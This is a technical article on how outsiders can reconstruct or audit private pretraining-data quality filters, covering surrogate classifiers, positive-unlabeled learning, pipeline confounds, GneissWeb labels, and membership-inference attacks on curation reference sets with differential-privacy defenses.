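Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, as did larger schools. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Each doubling of local home values was associated with a one-point increase. Together these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

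Subject matter had a larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. The surrogate gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, so "quality" here had little to do with accuracy. It also scored fan fiction higher than Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays.

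Gururangan and colleagues reported scores, but OpenAI's keep rule turns small differences in score into larger relative differences in keep rate. Each additional 0.01 in score raises a document's chance of passing the filter by a relative 5% to 9%. An election article that scored 0.75 would pass about nine times as often as a food article that scored 0.40.

OpenAI's own filter is probably biased in the same direction, because a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia, books and popular news sites is likely to favor text that resembles them. The sizes of the effects are much less certain because they depend on the substitute texts and on settings that OpenAI never published.

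Later research can repeat any errors in the surrogate. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves, used the same implementation, settings and training examples for its version of the GPT-3 filter, so agreement between the two audits is not independent evidence about OpenAI's filter. Researchers also sometimes refer to a surrogate as if it were the original. Gururangan and colleagues cite *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* as showing that aggressive use of "the GPT-3 quality filter" harms a model's performance, although that experiment used a fastText substitute.

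### Why the reference set reveals so much

The rebuilders tried hard to match OpenAI's reference set because, together with the pool, it nearly determines how a filter of this type ranks documents. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool. Let r(x) be how common documents like x are in the reference set, and p(x) how common they are in the pool. Of the training examples like x, a share r(x)/(r(x) + p(x)) comes from the reference set. An ideal classifier gives that share as its score, so the odds are:

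score/(1 − score) = r(x)/p(x)

If the developer uses unequal numbers, all the odds change by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking doesn't depend on the type of classifier either, as long as the classifier is close to ideal. An outsider with the reference set and the pool can therefore train a new classifier and get nearly the same ranking without the original weights. For a filter with a fixed threshold, the outsider can then use the keep rate to set the cutoff.

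*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain why such filters don't simply select text that resembles the reference set. A small invented example shows the difference.

| Type of page | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics explanations | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 0.80 |
| News reports | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.33 |

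News reports are five times as common as physics explanations in the reference set, yet they score lower because they outnumber physics explanations by an even larger factor in the pool. An outsider who ranked page types only by how common they are in the reference set would put these two in the wrong order.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models on smaller and smaller top-scoring portions of a web dataset, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science. But for most of the reference sets, stricter filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text. With two of the sets, the models became worse at this than a model trained on the whole dataset.

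To find out why, they divided one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering improved prediction only for the high-scoring parts, the ones least like ordinary web text. A kept set can therefore misrepresent its reference set, which matters when trying to recover a secret reference set from a released dataset.

Real classifiers use a limited set of features and a finite number of examples, and they can learn things unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind are prone to learn text length. Two developers who started from the same reference set but cut its documents to different lengths could get different rankings.

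The ratio also doesn't apply to every filter. When a language model labels documents according to a written prompt, there may be no reference set to discover, and a reconstruction would need the prompt and the labeling model instead.

### Copies that only need to be as useful

Builders of open datasets also work from published descriptions, though they mainly need data that is as useful as the original. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate the training data of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Meta had named seven sources in its report and described each in about a paragraph.

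For the web text, Meta had used five Common Crawl releases from 2017 to 2020 and a linear classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites as references. It had not named the releases, the threshold or the details of the classifier. Weber and colleagues made these choices:

- They used one release from each year from 2019 to 2023. At least three of the five therefore fell outside Meta's period.
- They extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a fastText classifier that looked at single words.
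- They set the threshold at 0.25 because that gave roughly the same amount of Common Crawl text as Meta had reported.

The last choice has the same weakness as the comparison of keep rates for GPT-3. A threshold chosen to match the size of the original dataset will give a dataset of that size even if the classifier ranks documents quite differently. The mismatch in dates also limits fidelity, because the classifier can't select pages that are missing from its pool.

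Weber and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the recreated data. It averaged 43.1% across 16 tasks from a standard benchmark collection, 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size. On a second set of eight tasks, both models averaged 68.8%, but only because LLaMA did unusually badly on ARC-Easy. LLaMA was ahead on six of the other seven tasks.

The gap is weak evidence about the filter. Weber and colleagues attribute it partly to differences in the data and partly to their hardware, which forced them to use a less suitable number format and a lower learning rate. The classifier also selected pages for only one of the seven sources, Common Crawl, and the other six had gaps of their own. Even an exact tie would not have shown that the rebuilt filter matched the original, because models trained on different documents can perform equally well.

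For example, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested newer filters in *GAPERON*, a report on a set of open French and English models. They trained four small models on different selections of English web text, and the models trained on the two best selections scored similarly well on five benchmarks. One selection came from FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset filtered for educational value by a classifier. The other was the top 10% of a different dataset, ranked by the researchers' own classifier, which rates accuracy, clarity and general writing quality.

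### Similar descriptions, different rankings

Godey and colleagues also tested directly how much quality classifiers can differ. They took 35 questions from MMLU (a broad academic exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions), and wrote each question and its answer as a document. They then mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers.

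The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K document in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank them high, though less consistently, and the researchers' own classifier gave them no marked advantage. A developer could truthfully describe all three as classifiers that select high-quality web text, even though they ranked these documents very differently.

Godey and colleagues trace the differences to the training examples. The DCLM classifier learned from instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations, which often consist of a short question and a direct answer, much like a benchmark item. FineWeb-Edu's labels came from a prompt about usefulness for teaching. The prompt for Godey and colleagues' classifier covered six general criteria, including factual accuracy, coherence and grammar, and did not single out educational text.

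These differences can affect the finished training data. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of a pool, a document that always gets through becomes about 20 times as common in the kept set as it was in the pool. OLMo 2's developers used the DCLM classifier, and Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU questions in its training data. They found copies of 1% in the data of its predecessor, whose developers used another classifier. The two datasets differed in other ways too, so the filter may account for only part of the increase.

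The test had only 35 items, and written-out exam questions are unusual documents, so the four classifiers may agree much more often on ordinary pages. But unusual documents are often the ones that matter to a security reviewer, and on these items a vague description of the filter would have been little help in predicting its decisions.

Even a complete prompt leaves some uncertainty about the filter. Godey and colleagues published the prompt they used to have a large language model label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the large model. On 10,000 documents, the classifier reproduced 81% of the labels. It found 1,930 of the 2,493 documents that the large model had rated high, and also rated 700 others high. When the labels are reduced to high or not high, the intersection over union is 0.60 and kappa is 0.67.

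These figures measure agreement between an imitation and its original, unlike the F1 scores of the GPT-3 surrogates. The researchers had the exact prompt, the labeling model and half a million labels. An outsider would probably do worse with only the prompt and a guess at which model OpenAI or another developer had used with it.

### Parts that anyone can run

A description can also name a component that is already public, so an outsider doesn't have to imitate it. One of LLaMA's seven sources was C4, an open web dataset, so Weber and colleagues downloaded it for their version, where it makes up about 15% of the text. Meta had also processed its Common Crawl text with CCNet, a published program that removes duplicates and sorts pages by how closely their language resembles Wikipedia's. Weber and colleagues could run CCNet too, but they had to guess which of its quality groups Meta had kept.

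Some components of private filters are available as online services. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the company's Moderation API, along with "safety classifiers", among the tools that keep harmful and sensitive content out of the training data. Outsiders can therefore query one component of this filter, as they can with the GPT-4o filter.

The answers show how the public service classifies a text today. OpenAI may have used an earlier version on the training data, or set different thresholds. The card also doesn't explain how the API and the other classifiers work together. If either one can remove a document on its own, the private filter may remove a text that the public service passes. If both have to flag it, the filter may keep a text that the service flags.

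## Training a surrogate from released filtered data

Some developers keep a filter private but publish the documents that passed it. If the unfiltered pool is also public, an outsider can label each document in it as kept or removed by checking whether it appears in the published set. This can provide billions of labeled examples without querying the filter. However, the labels reflect the whole pipeline, and the outsider usually wants to know what one classifier in it did.

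### Recovering the labels

The procedure has five steps:

1. Get the pool, usually the Common Crawl releases that the developer named.
2. Look up each document of the pool in the kept set.
3. Label it "kept" if it is there and "dropped" if it isn't.
4. Train a classifier on most of the labeled documents.
5. Compare the classifier's decisions with the labels of the rest.

Common Crawl gives every capture of a page its own identifier, and many datasets preserve it. Each entry in *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a released web dataset, includes the page's address, the identifier, the date of capture and the name of the crawl file. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) matched pages between versions of a dataset by identifier and date together. The address alone is less reliable because a crawler may visit the same page many times, and the filter may have kept one version and dropped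 another. If a dataset has neither identifiers nor addresses, an outsider can search for the text itself, but the pipeline may have changed it.

The same program should extract the text of the kept and dropped documents. If the kept documents come from the release and the dropped ones from Common Crawl's pre-extracted text, the surrogate can score very well by recognizing each program's layout, without learning anything about the filter. The test documents should come from websites absent from training, because pages on one site share menus and stock phrases that a classifier can memorize.

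Matching is unnecessary when the developer also publishes the dropped documents. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2*, which covers more than a thousand languages, includes files of removed documents. Eurolingua's *Fineweb2-Classifier* is a collection of training sets that seem to come from these files. One has 11.2 million entries marked "filtered" and another has 11.7 million marked "removed". The collection is the closest public example of the procedure, but its listing gives no accuracy for the resulting classifier.

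### How close a trained copy can get

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of what clean labels make possible. The language model's developers trained two classifiers to predict a judge's keep-or-drop labels and tested them on web pages left out of training. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "keep" document scores higher than a randomly chosen "drop" document. Guessing gives 0.5. They also tested the public classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which were trained on other definitions of quality.

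An AUC alone doesn't determine how many documents two filters both keep, but we can estimate the number with a simple model. In this model, the scores of "keep" and "drop" documents follow bell curves of equal width, and the judge and the classifier each keep 10% of the pool.

| Classifier | AUC | Share of the judge's choices it would also keep |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier trained on the judge's labels | 0.949 | about 69% |
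| fastText trained on the same labels | 0.850 | about 46% |
| Better of the two public classifiers | 0.664 | about 22% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 10% |

Training a surrogate on the filter's own decisions therefore helps far more than using a respected public classifier. The table also suggests that even the best surrogate would miss nearly a third of the documents the judge kept. A private fastText filter should be easier for a fastText surrogate to match, since both would be the same type of model.

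If the developer releases scores as well, the outsider can train the surrogate to predict the score instead of the decision. A released dataset normally has scores only for the documents that passed, so the lowest of them is close to the threshold. The missing scores don't matter for a linear filter, because the same weights apply on both sides of the threshold and the outsider can solve for them using the kept documents. A surrogate for a neural network would have to extrapolate to lower scores. The outsider can improve the extrapolation by adding the dropped documents to the training data, though their scores are known only to be below the threshold.

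The Olmo 3 developers repeated their best documents up to seven times. If a developer releases data with the repeats left in, the number of copies is also a coarse quality score for each document relative to others on the same topic.

### When the dropped documents are unknown

A developer may release only a sample of the documents its filter kept. If a document is missing from the sample, the filter may have dropped it, or the developer may not have released it. The outsider therefore knows that some documents passed but doesn't know the status of many others. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabeled examples.

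Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple correction. Let f(x) be the chance that the filter keeps a document like x, and let c be the share of kept documents that the developer released. If the developer chose them at random, c is the same for every kind of document. A classifier trained to tell released documents from all the others estimates a different quantity, g(x), the chance that a document like x is in the release. To be in the release, a document must pass the filter and then be chosen, so:

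g(x) = c · f(x), and therefore f(x) = g(x)/c

The outsider estimates c by averaging g(x) over released documents that the classifier didn't train on. This works because a document that the filter is certain to keep has f(x) = 1, so g(x) = c.

Suppose the pool has 1,000,000 documents, the developer released 20,000, and the average of g(x) over the held-out released documents is 0.20. The filter then kept about 20,000/0.20 = 100,000 documents, which is 10% of the pool. Three documents that are not in the release might look like this:

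| Document | g(x) | f(x) = g(x)/0.20 | Chance that the filter kept it, given that it is not in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

An outsider who applied a cut-off of 0.5 to g(x) without the correction would reject all three, because g(x) cannot exceed c. The right cut-off is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, which accepts A and B. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so an outsider who already knows the keep rate doesn't need c.

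The last column comes from Elkan and Noto's formula for an unreleased document, ((1 − c)/c) · g(x)/(1 − g(x)). Their second method uses the result to weight examples for training a new classifier. Document B would enter the training data twice, as a kept document with weight 0.55 and as a dropped one with weight 0.45.

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein database records, with 2,453 known to be relevant and 4,906 unlabeled. Of the unlabeled records, 348 were also relevant. A classifier trained on all the true labels had an F1 score of 0.947. Dividing by c gave 0.931, and the weighted method gave 0.942. The test was easy because 88% of the relevant records had labels. If a developer released 1% of a kept set, nearly all the kept documents would be unlabeled, and a small error in c would have a large effect.

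The estimate of c also depends on how good the classifier is. If it cannot fully distinguish kept documents from dropped ones, the average of g(x) will be too low, and the outsider will overestimate the keep rate. If the outsider has a sample of kept documents and a separate sample of web pages, but cannot tell what fraction of the pool the developer released, this method cannot recover the keep rate.

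Testing a surrogate on such data needs a correction too. In the example, a perfect surrogate would keep 100,000 documents, but only 20,000 of them would be in the release. A test that treats unreleased documents as rejected would count the other 80,000 as mistakes and put the surrogate's precision at 20%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct standard performance measures when the share of positives among the unlabeled examples is known.

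Random release is a strong assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) says that most data of this kind has selection biases, for example because the labeled examples are the most obvious ones. A developer might release only the highest-scoring documents, which would make the filter look stricter than it is. Or the developer might leave out news sites for legal reasons, and the surrogate would then wrongly predict that the filter rejects news. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* explains that correcting for this bias usually requires either an estimate of each document's chance of release or restrictive assumptions about how the developer chose. An outsider seldom has good grounds for either.

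### Why a document is missing

Even with the complete kept set, a document labeled "dropped" may have been removed by a step other than the private classifier. Of the web documents that Olmo 3's pipeline removed, fewer than 3% reached the classifier and the mixing step. A surrogate trained on the whole pool would mostly learn to recognize spam, foreign languages and very short pages.

Each step leaves a different pattern in the labels, which can help an outsider to identify it.

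| Cause | Pattern in the labels | How to reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Pages with a certain layout are missing, whatever their subject | Run the developer's extraction program on the pool |
| An earlier rule | The keep rate drops abruptly to zero, for example below a certain length | Apply the rule to the pool before training |
| Duplicate removal | Nearly identical texts have opposite labels, and much-copied text seems unwelcome | Group the copies and label the group "kept" if any copy is in the kept set |
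| Random sampling | The keep rate is lower by the same factor for every kind of document | Use Elkan and Noto's correction |
| Mixing by topic | Whole topics have unusually high or low keep rates | Compare documents within a topic |

The choice of text extraction program has a large effect on which pages the filter keeps. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the DCLM pipeline three times on the same pages, changing only the extraction program. Of the pages that survived at least once, 61% survived with only one of the three programs. Someone with DCLM's exact classifier and rules could still get a very different kept set by extracting the text differently. Training models on the results wouldn't reveal the mistake. Over three training runs, models trained on text from two of the programs averaged 28.3 and 28.6 on a standard set of tasks, a difference well within the variation between runs.

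The differences between the programs were also systematic. Among websites with at least 50 surviving pages, about one in thirteen had at least 80% of those pages come from a single program. One program, jusText, generally deletes tables, so a page that is mostly a table may disappear for that reason alone. If a site with many such pages were missing from a kept set, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the quality classifier was biased against it.

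Different pipelines can also drop the same page at different steps. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from crawler tarpits, traps that feed junk text to web crawlers. Pages from one tarpit, Iocaine, consist of little more than links. FineWeb's extraction program found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 such pages, so they never reached FineWeb's quality rules. Two other pipelines extracted the link text, and a later quality filter removed it. All three pipelines produce the label "dropped", but the label reflects a quality filter's decision in only two of them.

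A surrogate also needs text in the same form that the private filter received. In the same study, 68.1% of the pages from another tarpit, Nepenthes, passed a filter based on text predictability, but only 1.2% passed after the researchers removed the page code.

The general remedy is to compare only documents that passed the same earlier steps. An outsider can run the known steps on the pool and train the surrogate only on the documents that pass. Some developers make this easy by building one dataset from another. FineWeb-Edu is FineWeb filtered by an educational-quality classifier, so a document that is in FineWeb but not in FineWeb-Edu passed all the earlier steps.

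Copies of the earlier steps have to be very accurate, because those steps remove so many documents. Suppose an outsider imitated every step before Olmo 3's classifier and mistakenly let through 1% of the 243 billion documents that those steps removed. The classifier would then seem to have dropped those 2.4 billion documents as well as the 6.6 billion it really dropped, so about 27% of the "dropped" labels would be wrong. Adding labels reduced the error in Gaikwad's extraction experiments, but it wouldn't correct this mistake, because the extra labels would be wrong in the same way.

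A surrogate trained on documents that passed the earlier filtering steps can only predict what the classifier does with documents that reach it. To predict whether a new page would end up in the training set, an outsider has to run the page through imitations of those earlier steps before applying the surrogate.

### How much of the trace comes from the quality filter

Mansour and Heckel, whose small language model could tell C4 from FineWeb, also trained it to distinguish three datasets. It correctly identified text from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The developers of all three datasets had used similar filtering rules and duplicate removal, and none had used a learned quality filter. In another version of the test, a much larger model scored 82%, compared with 73% for the small one. The differences between the datasets can also be detected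 in text generated by models trained on them.

To find out which features identified a passage's source dataset, Mansour and Heckel altered the text of C4 and FineWeb and retrained the classifier after each change. The two researchers who tried the task on the original text averaged 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
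| Rewritten by a language model, with the format preserved | 83.2% |
| Rewritten without instructions about format | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, lists and other formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Changing the wording while preserving the format lowered the classifier's score by about 4 points, and removing the format while preserving the wording lowered it by 15, so the classifier relied more on layout than on wording. Some of its remaining performance may come from differences between the source pools. C4's text is all from April 2019, while FineWeb covers many years, so a reference to a later event would point to FineWeb.

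Two of the pairwise comparisons separate the effect of a quality classifier from that of the other steps. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that an educational classifier kept, so the two datasets share the same extraction and rules. Mansour and Heckel's model distinguished them 78% of the time. Because the datasets overlap, the highest possible accuracy is about 97%, judging by their sizes. C4 and FineWeb, which differ in the other steps but both lack a learned quality filter, were easier to tell apart, at 87%. DCLM was the easiest to recognize, at 97% or more against every other dataset. Mansour and Heckel attribute this partly to its extraction program, which often puts blank lines between sentences.

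Pipelines leave strong traces, but a classifier that detects them may have learned little about the quality filter. These percentages don't measure fidelity, because every test compared one kept set with another rather than kept documents with dropped ones. They show how easily a surrogate could get a high test score for the wrong reason. An outsider can check for this by removing the formatting from both classes and retraining. If accuracy falls sharply, the surrogate was probably relying on layout. The check isn't conclusive, because the private filter might respond to layout too.

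### GneissWeb as a test case

GneissWeb, IBM's filtered web dataset, has nearly everything an outsider could want. IBM built it from FineWeb, so the pool is public and every document in it has already passed FineWeb's extraction, rules and removal of near duplicates. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, describe how they reduced about 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. They first cut out repeated passages of more than 50 tokens. They then kept a document if it met both of these conditions:

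- At least one of two fastText classifiers gave it a score above that classifier's threshold.
- It was easy enough to read, or its number of tokens per character was within a normal range.

One of the classifiers is DCLM's, and the other was trained on synthetic textbooks, stories and articles, and on web pages that a language model rated as educational. Readability depends on sentence length and the number of short words. The limits in the second condition are looser for science, education, technology and medicine, which four more fastText classifiers detect. The rule kept about 51.3% of a sample of more than two billion documents.

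A GneissWeb label combines the outputs of several classifiers and formulas. A document may be missing from the dataset because both quality scores were low, or because it was hard to read and had an odd number of tokens per character. A surrogate with a single linear score can't reproduce this rule exactly. It would have to use the same weights for documents that passed for resembling DCLM's reference set and documents that passed for resembling textbooks.

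The performance of trained models would help little in finding the rule. Emami Gohari and colleagues compared five ways of combining the same components. Small models trained on the resulting datasets had average scores between 51.1 and 51.7, and several of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

IBM released a 28-gigabyte Bloom filter for checking whether a document is in GneissWeb. A Bloom filter stores a list compactly as a long row of bits, which all start at 0. To add a document, a program computes several positions from the document's identifier and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a document, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is still 0, the document is definitely not on the list. If all of them are 1, the document is probably on it, although other documents may have set those bits by chance.

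These chance matches should be rare. Judging by FineWeb's size and the keep rate, GneissWeb has roughly 11 billion documents, so the Bloom filter has about 20 bits per document. A well-designed filter with that many bits wrongly accepts fewer than one in 10,000 documents that aren't in the dataset, so it adds far less label noise than the other pipeline steps can.

Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) reports that the nonprofit then used the Bloom filter to annotate its own archive. According to a later post, Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026), it took all the pages in FineWeb, checked whether each was in GneissWeb, and computed each page's four subject scores. The annotations cover crawls from 2013 to spring 2024. Anyone can now download these labels instead of running a large matching job to produce them.

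These labels apply only to documents that IBM has already processed, because the Bloom filter checks a document's identifier, not its text. If someone copied a GneissWeb page word for word onto a new website, the next crawl would give the copy a new identifier, and the Bloom filter would almost certainly report it as absent. It would do the same for any other new page, whatever its quality. A page that FineWeb's developers had removed would also be absent, although IBM never applied its rule to it. To predict how IBM's rule would classify new text, an outsider needs a surrogate trained on the labels, or the rule itself.

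The labels also don't quite match the text, because IBM's rule assessed documents after IBM had cut repeated passages from them. FineWeb's text still contains those passages, so a surrogate trained on it would learn from slightly different documents. IBM notes that, for the same reason, selecting FineWeb documents with the Bloom filter only approximates GneissWeb. An outsider could reduce the mismatch by removing the repeated passages before training.

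GneissWeb is unusual because a surrogate's predictions on new text could be checked against the real rule. IBM published its fastText classifiers, the software for the other measurements and a notebook that recreates the recipe, and DCLM's classifier is also public. A researcher could train a surrogate on the Bloom filter's labels alone, as if the rule were private, and then compare it with the real rule on any text. Nobody appears to have published such a test. epfml's *FineWeb-HQ*, a collection from a research group at the Swiss university EPFL, could be used for a similar test because it includes both the filtered data and the classifier's weights.

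Agreement with IBM's rule would be easy to interpret because the rule keeps about half of its pool, so a surrogate that rejected everything would agree with it only 49% of the time. The most useful test documents would be pages crawled after spring 2024, texts from groups whose keep rates an auditor might want to compare, and texts unlike anything in FineWeb. With a private filter, an outsider could measure a surrogate's fidelity only on documents from the old pool. A test on GneissWeb could show how much that measurement overstates fidelity on new text.

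## Recovering the private examples that guided a filter

A released dataset can also reveal which examples were in the filter's reference set, which matters most when that set is confidential. For example, a hospital could use a few thousand patient scans to pick out similar public images, then train a model on the public images alone. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) found in *Curation Leaks* that a model trained this way can still reveal which private examples guided the selection, even though it never trained on them.

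Their attacks are a form of membership inference. The attacker has a list of candidates and tries to work out which were in the reference set. The reference set largely determines how a filter ranks documents, so the ranking carries some information about the set. How much the ranking reveals about one item depends on how the filter combines the items.

### Two ways of selecting by example

Wahdany and colleagues studied two methods. The first is nearest-neighbor selection. An embedding model turns every public document x and every reference item t into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar items get vectors pointing in similar directions. A document's score is its similarity to the closest reference item:

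s(x) = max over t of cos(x, t)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. One close match is therefore enough for a document to pass the filter.

Researchers use similar rules for text. *OPUS* (2026) scores each document by its highest similarity to any sample from a set of benchmarks (standard tests for language models). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks 10 million documents by their similarity to each of more than 14,000 benchmark examples, and scores each document by its best rank. Comparing the whole pool with every example would take too long, so a fastText classifier learns to predict which documents score in the top 10%.

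The second method selects documents by their estimated influence on a model. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how small changes to a model's weights would affect its output on one example. When the gradients of two examples are similar, training on one tends to help with the other. A technique called TRAK uses gradients to estimate how much each public document would help with each reference item, and the filter averages the estimates over all n items:

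s(x) = (1/n) · Σ influence(x, t)

*DsDm* (2024) applied TRAK to choosing training data for language models, and Wahdany and colleagues followed its approach for images.

### How a score gives a reference item away

Suppose an attacker thinks three items, A, B and C, may have been in a nearest-neighbor filter's reference set. The developer has published the scores of two documents, and the attacker can compute how similar each document is to each item.

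| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Document 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each document's score equals its similarity to B, so B was in the reference set. A was not, because it would have raised document 1's score to 0.80. The attacker can't tell whether C was in the set, since both scores would be the same either way. With millions of documents, the attack in *Curation Leaks* counts a vote for a candidate whenever its similarity to a document equals that document's score, and a vote against it whenever its similarity is higher.

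The kept set reveals less. If the developer published only the documents that scored above 0.55, the attacker would see document 1 but not document 2, and could conclude only that the reference set contained A, B or both. Other documents would narrow this down. If the filter had dropped a document very similar to A, for example, A could not have been in the set. Wahdany and colleagues' method starts by assuming that every candidate was in the reference set, runs the filter, and compares the result with the real kept set. It then removes the candidates that account for the wrongly kept documents and repeats the process, for about ten runs in total.

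With TRAK, every score is the sum of small contributions from all the reference items. Each score therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown memberships, much as scores from a linear filter give equations in its weights. But in a set of n items, each contributes only 1/n of the average, which is 1% for a set of 100 and 0.002% for a set of 50,000. All the scores also come from a single averaged gradient, which had 32,768 entries in these experiments, so even millions of scores provide at most 32,768 independent equations.

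A more general attack works for both methods. The attacker runs the selection on many random subsets of the candidates. These experiments used 256 subsets, with each candidate in half of them. For each candidate, the attacker finds the public document whose score changes most when the candidate is present, then checks whether that document's real score looks more like its scores with the candidate or without it.

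### What the attacks recovered

The pool was CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 million captioned images. The reference sets came from six image datasets: three of everyday objects and animals, one of food, one of satellite photographs and one of medical images. Wahdany and colleagues measured the share of true members that an attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, compared with the 1% of members that guessing would identify.

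| What the attacker sees | Nearest-neighbor selection | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 98.4% of members (CIFAR-10, 1,000 reference images) | 100% (CIFAR-10, 1,000 reference images), but near chance in the main comparison |
| Kept set | every reference item that influenced a score | almost nothing in the main comparison |
| Final model | up to 21.4% (satellite photographs, 100 reference images) | strong leakage for small reference sets, fading as they grow |

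CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

Nearest-neighbor selection exposes only the reference items that are the closest match for some public example. The rest influence no score, so they leave nothing to detect. These hidden items made up 98.28% of the medical dataset and 34.16% of STL-10, one of the everyday datasets. The medical images were probably safer because the public pool contained few images like them. A larger reference set has a smaller share of its items exposed, but the exposed items are just as easy to identify.

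A developer can't solve the problem by removing the exposed items, because other items then become the closest matches. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the most vulnerable 5% determined the scores of 31.1% of the pool. When Wahdany and colleagues removed them and ran the selection again, more than 80% of the reference items became more vulnerable.

TRAK's averaging protects large reference sets much better than small ones. Wahdany and colleagues describe sets of fewer than 5,000 items as highly vulnerable and report near-chance results for large ones. But in one of their experiments, with 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, an attack that solved the linear equations by least squares had an AUC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The near-chance results may depend on the attack used as well as the size of the set. Averaging alone therefore isn't reliable protection for even a large reference set if the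 scores are public.

In the final-model attack, the attacker must plant material in the public pool before the developer selects from it, then look for traces of that material in the trained model. Training a large model for every test would have cost too much, so Wahdany and colleagues recorded whether the filter selected the planted items, as a stand-in for finding their traces in a model. They checked separately that such items can leave a detectable trace. The 21.4% figure therefore assumes that the attacker reads every trace correctly.

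How useful that rate is to an attacker depends on what fraction of the candidates are members. If the list has 100 members and 100 non-members, the attack correctly flags about 21 members and wrongly flags about one non-member. If the same 100 members are among 10,000 candidates, it still flags about 21 members but also about 99 non-members, so most of the candidates it flags are non-members.

### Adding noise to protect the reference set

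The standard defense is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single item can change the result much. Let M be the selection procedure, and let D and D′ be two reference sets that differ in one item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition limits every membership attack, including those not yet invented. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most about 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 5, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer constrains the attack.

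Wahdany and colleagues tested noisy versions of both methods with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and δ = 0.00001. They also tried a variant that compares each document with the average of the reference vectors instead of with the nearest one. The table gives the share of members that an attack on the scores identified while again wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

| ε | Nearest neighbor | Average vector | TRAK |
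|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

At ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection, so these low figures apply only to the attack that the researchers tried. They fitted that attack to scores without noise, and it relied on one document per candidate. An attacker who expected the noise could average some of it out by combining many documents with the same nearest neighbor. The formula for the nearest-neighbor version also sets the noise for one score at a time. Privacy losses add up, so the ε for a release of 12.8 million scores would be far higher than the one in the table.

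Wahdany and colleagues didn't measure how well models perform when trained on the noisy selections, so how much the noise harms the filter is also unknown. The harm could be severe for the nearest-neighbor version. The noise has a standard deviation of (2/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), or about 0.97 at ε = 10. That is nearly the whole difference between a perfect match and an unrelated document, so the filter would be choosing almost at random. Averaging the vectors needs far less noise, and the same noise can be used for all the scores, but the filter then favors documents near the center of the reference set and may miss those that closely match one unusual item.

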